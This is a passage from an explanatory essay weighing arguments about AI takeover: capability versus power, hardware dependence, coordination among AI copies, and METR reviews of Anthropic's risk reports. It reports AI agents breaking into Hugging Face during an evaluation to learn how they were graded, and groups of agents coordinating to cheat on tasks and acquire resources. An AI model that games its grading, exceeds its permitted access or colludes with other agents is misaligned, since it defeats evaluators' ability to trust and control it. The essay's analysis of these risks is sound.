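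The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a broader reply in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, arguing that however capable an AI is, people decide which tasks to give it and what it may access. They expected organisations to be slow to trust AI with anything important. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about forecasting and persuasion, there is a ceiling on quality in the skills that matter most to Bostrom's story, and it doesn't depend on complexity theory. But this ceiling makes little difference to arguments in which AIs only equal humans, which depend on whether people will keep power from the AIs.

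During an evaluation in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They still don't consider rogue agents inherently catastrophic. They think known control methods would have prevented the break-in and that, with further investment, control can probably keep pace with capability.

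Kapoor and Narayanan also take comfort that the agents in these incidents were bad at hiding their tracks, and that people found out about them long before they could do serious harm. This is some evidence that we would get warnings before a disaster, but we can count only the incidents that somebody noticed. A warning also helps only if people act on it. Karnofsky expects warning signs too, but compares them to the signs before a revolution, when people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

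Another protection is that present-day agents are unreliable. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) argues that the best models are very capable but less dependable than most jobs require, and that this gap makes a sudden takeover unlikely for now. Errors add up over a long plan, and extra copies won't catch the mistakes that all of them make. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to last, since businesses want reliable agents and are working hard to get them.

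#### Who controls the hardware?

Copies of an AI depend on people to make their chips, guard the buildings that house them and supply their electricity. Humans can survive without computers, although many would suffer, but an AI can't. Karnofsky's population of AIs can also do only remote work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37 per cent of American jobs could be done from home. The rest include maintaining power lines and building chip factories, so AIs that defeated humanity before they had capable robots would soon run out of working hardware.

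The same point applies to a recent warning from Dario Amodei. According to Franzen, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Such a takeover would be a disaster, but people would still control the power stations, farms and armies, at least where these can work without a network.

Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for the AIs, but doesn't find this very comforting. He expects companies to spread AIs throughout the economy because this is profitable, and perhaps to let them operate large numbers of robots and weapons. Each such decision makes switching the AIs off more expensive. Keeping the number of AIs small would not be safe by itself either, as long as anyone can rent enough computing power to create many more. The description of that situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" comes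 from Carl Shulman, who advised Karnofsky on the post.

An AI's dependence on hardware therefore protects us well today but may protect us less every year. How quickly that changes depends on robotics and on what people choose to connect to AI systems, and hardness theorems don't determine either.

#### AIs on the human side

If many companies and governments have powerful AIs, perhaps the ones that behave well could stop the ones that don't. Suppose hostile AIs have a tenth of the world's AI chips and friendly ones have the rest. If both sides are similarly able, the friendly AIs could do nine times as much work. A ceiling on quality strengthens this defence, because it stops the hostile AIs from making up for their smaller numbers with better ideas.

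The defence can fail in two ways. Attack may be much easier than defence in some fields, so that nine defenders are too few for one attacker. The AIs we rely on for defence may also not be friendly. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from ours and are willing to cooperate with each other. In that case, the outcome depends on the strength of all the AIs together compared with that of all the humans.

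A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* adds that making the first very capable AI safe is not enough. Every later one must also be safe, or existing AIs must be able to stop any unsafe one and we must be able to trust them to do it. We can reasonably hope that rival AIs would stop an unsafe one, but we would still need to make AIs trustworthy.

#### Would the copies want the same thing?

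A group gains power from its size only if its members act together. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed an Indian empire of nearly 300 million people. They could do this only because hundreds of thousands of Indians served under them and the rest were not united against them. A hundred million AIs that each had a different aim would be no more dangerous as a group than the workforce of a large country.

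Copies of one model might share an aim because they were trained the same way, but whether they would depends on what kind of fault the training leaves behind. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, asks whether the greater danger is an AI that consistently has large unintended goals or one that has them only very rarely. RohanS thinks that current AIs behave roughly as intended in the vast majority of cases, and that this may well remain true of early superintelligences, but still puts the risk of existential catastrophe from the remaining cases above 10 per cent. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that AIs with consistently bad goals account for most of the danger.

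The argument from numbers is much stronger if the fault is always present than if only rare tasks trigger it. If one task in 10,000 triggers a harmful aim, then about 10,000 of a hundred million copies have such an aim at any moment, and more than 99.9 million don't. The harmful copies would have to win over the others or go unnoticed among them. If the fault is always present, all hundred million copies have it, and humans start with no reliable copies of that AI.

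The incidents in the summer of 2026 give some evidence about coordination. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of OpenAI's agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The agents "debated, pressured one another, anointed leaders", and some sacrificed themselves for the group. So agents can organise themselves without being superintelligent. But they had to argue and apply pressure, which suggests that their shared training had not given them identical aims. They were also pursuing success on a test, which is far from a lasting common purpose.

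### A reason to try

An argument that doesn't depend on quality superintelligence avoids the objection from complexity theory, but it may still be unsound for other reasons. Karnofsky starts by assuming the most disputed premise, that AIs will have aims opposed to ours and act on them together. He acknowledges this and thinks we should worry about anything able to defeat us, whatever its motives. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't tell us how likely a takeover is. Most countries could not resist an attack by a nuclear power, yet they don't expect to be attacked in any given year.

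Someone who wants to establish a serious risk of takeover must therefore show separately that AI systems are likely to have harmful aims. Experts disagree about how well we understand whether they are. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones. According to Franzen, by September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

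Nobody can check such an estimate at present. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or has only taught it to pass the tests. As a result, neither the people who warn of takeover nor the companies that say their models are safe can prove their case.

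### What the models could not do

One can also argue that a model is safe because it lacks the skills for a takeover, in which case its aims matter less. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

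The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had agreed that the risk from two older models was low, also partly because their capabilities were limited.

It matters which capabilities were limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case with the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models the report covers, point to other limits. In June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research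 task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably carry out AI research projects lasting several weeks entirely by itself.

The models already had speed and could be copied, but they lacked sound judgement, reliability over several weeks and probably the ability to act unnoticed. Experienced human professionals have the first two, and some criminals and spies have the third. The models therefore seemed safe because they fell short of capable people, not because they could never far exceed us. Human brains have all these abilities under the same complexity limits, so a theorem about NP-hard problems gives no reason to expect models to keep lacking them.

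The gap may already be closing. Based on tests in September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though the risk of catastrophe was still low.

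Measuring the gap is also becoming harder. METR's 38 tasks were too easy to show the limits of Mythos 5's abilities, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. If a company's best evidence of safety is that its models are not yet capable enough to be dangerous, it may find out too late that they have become dangerous.
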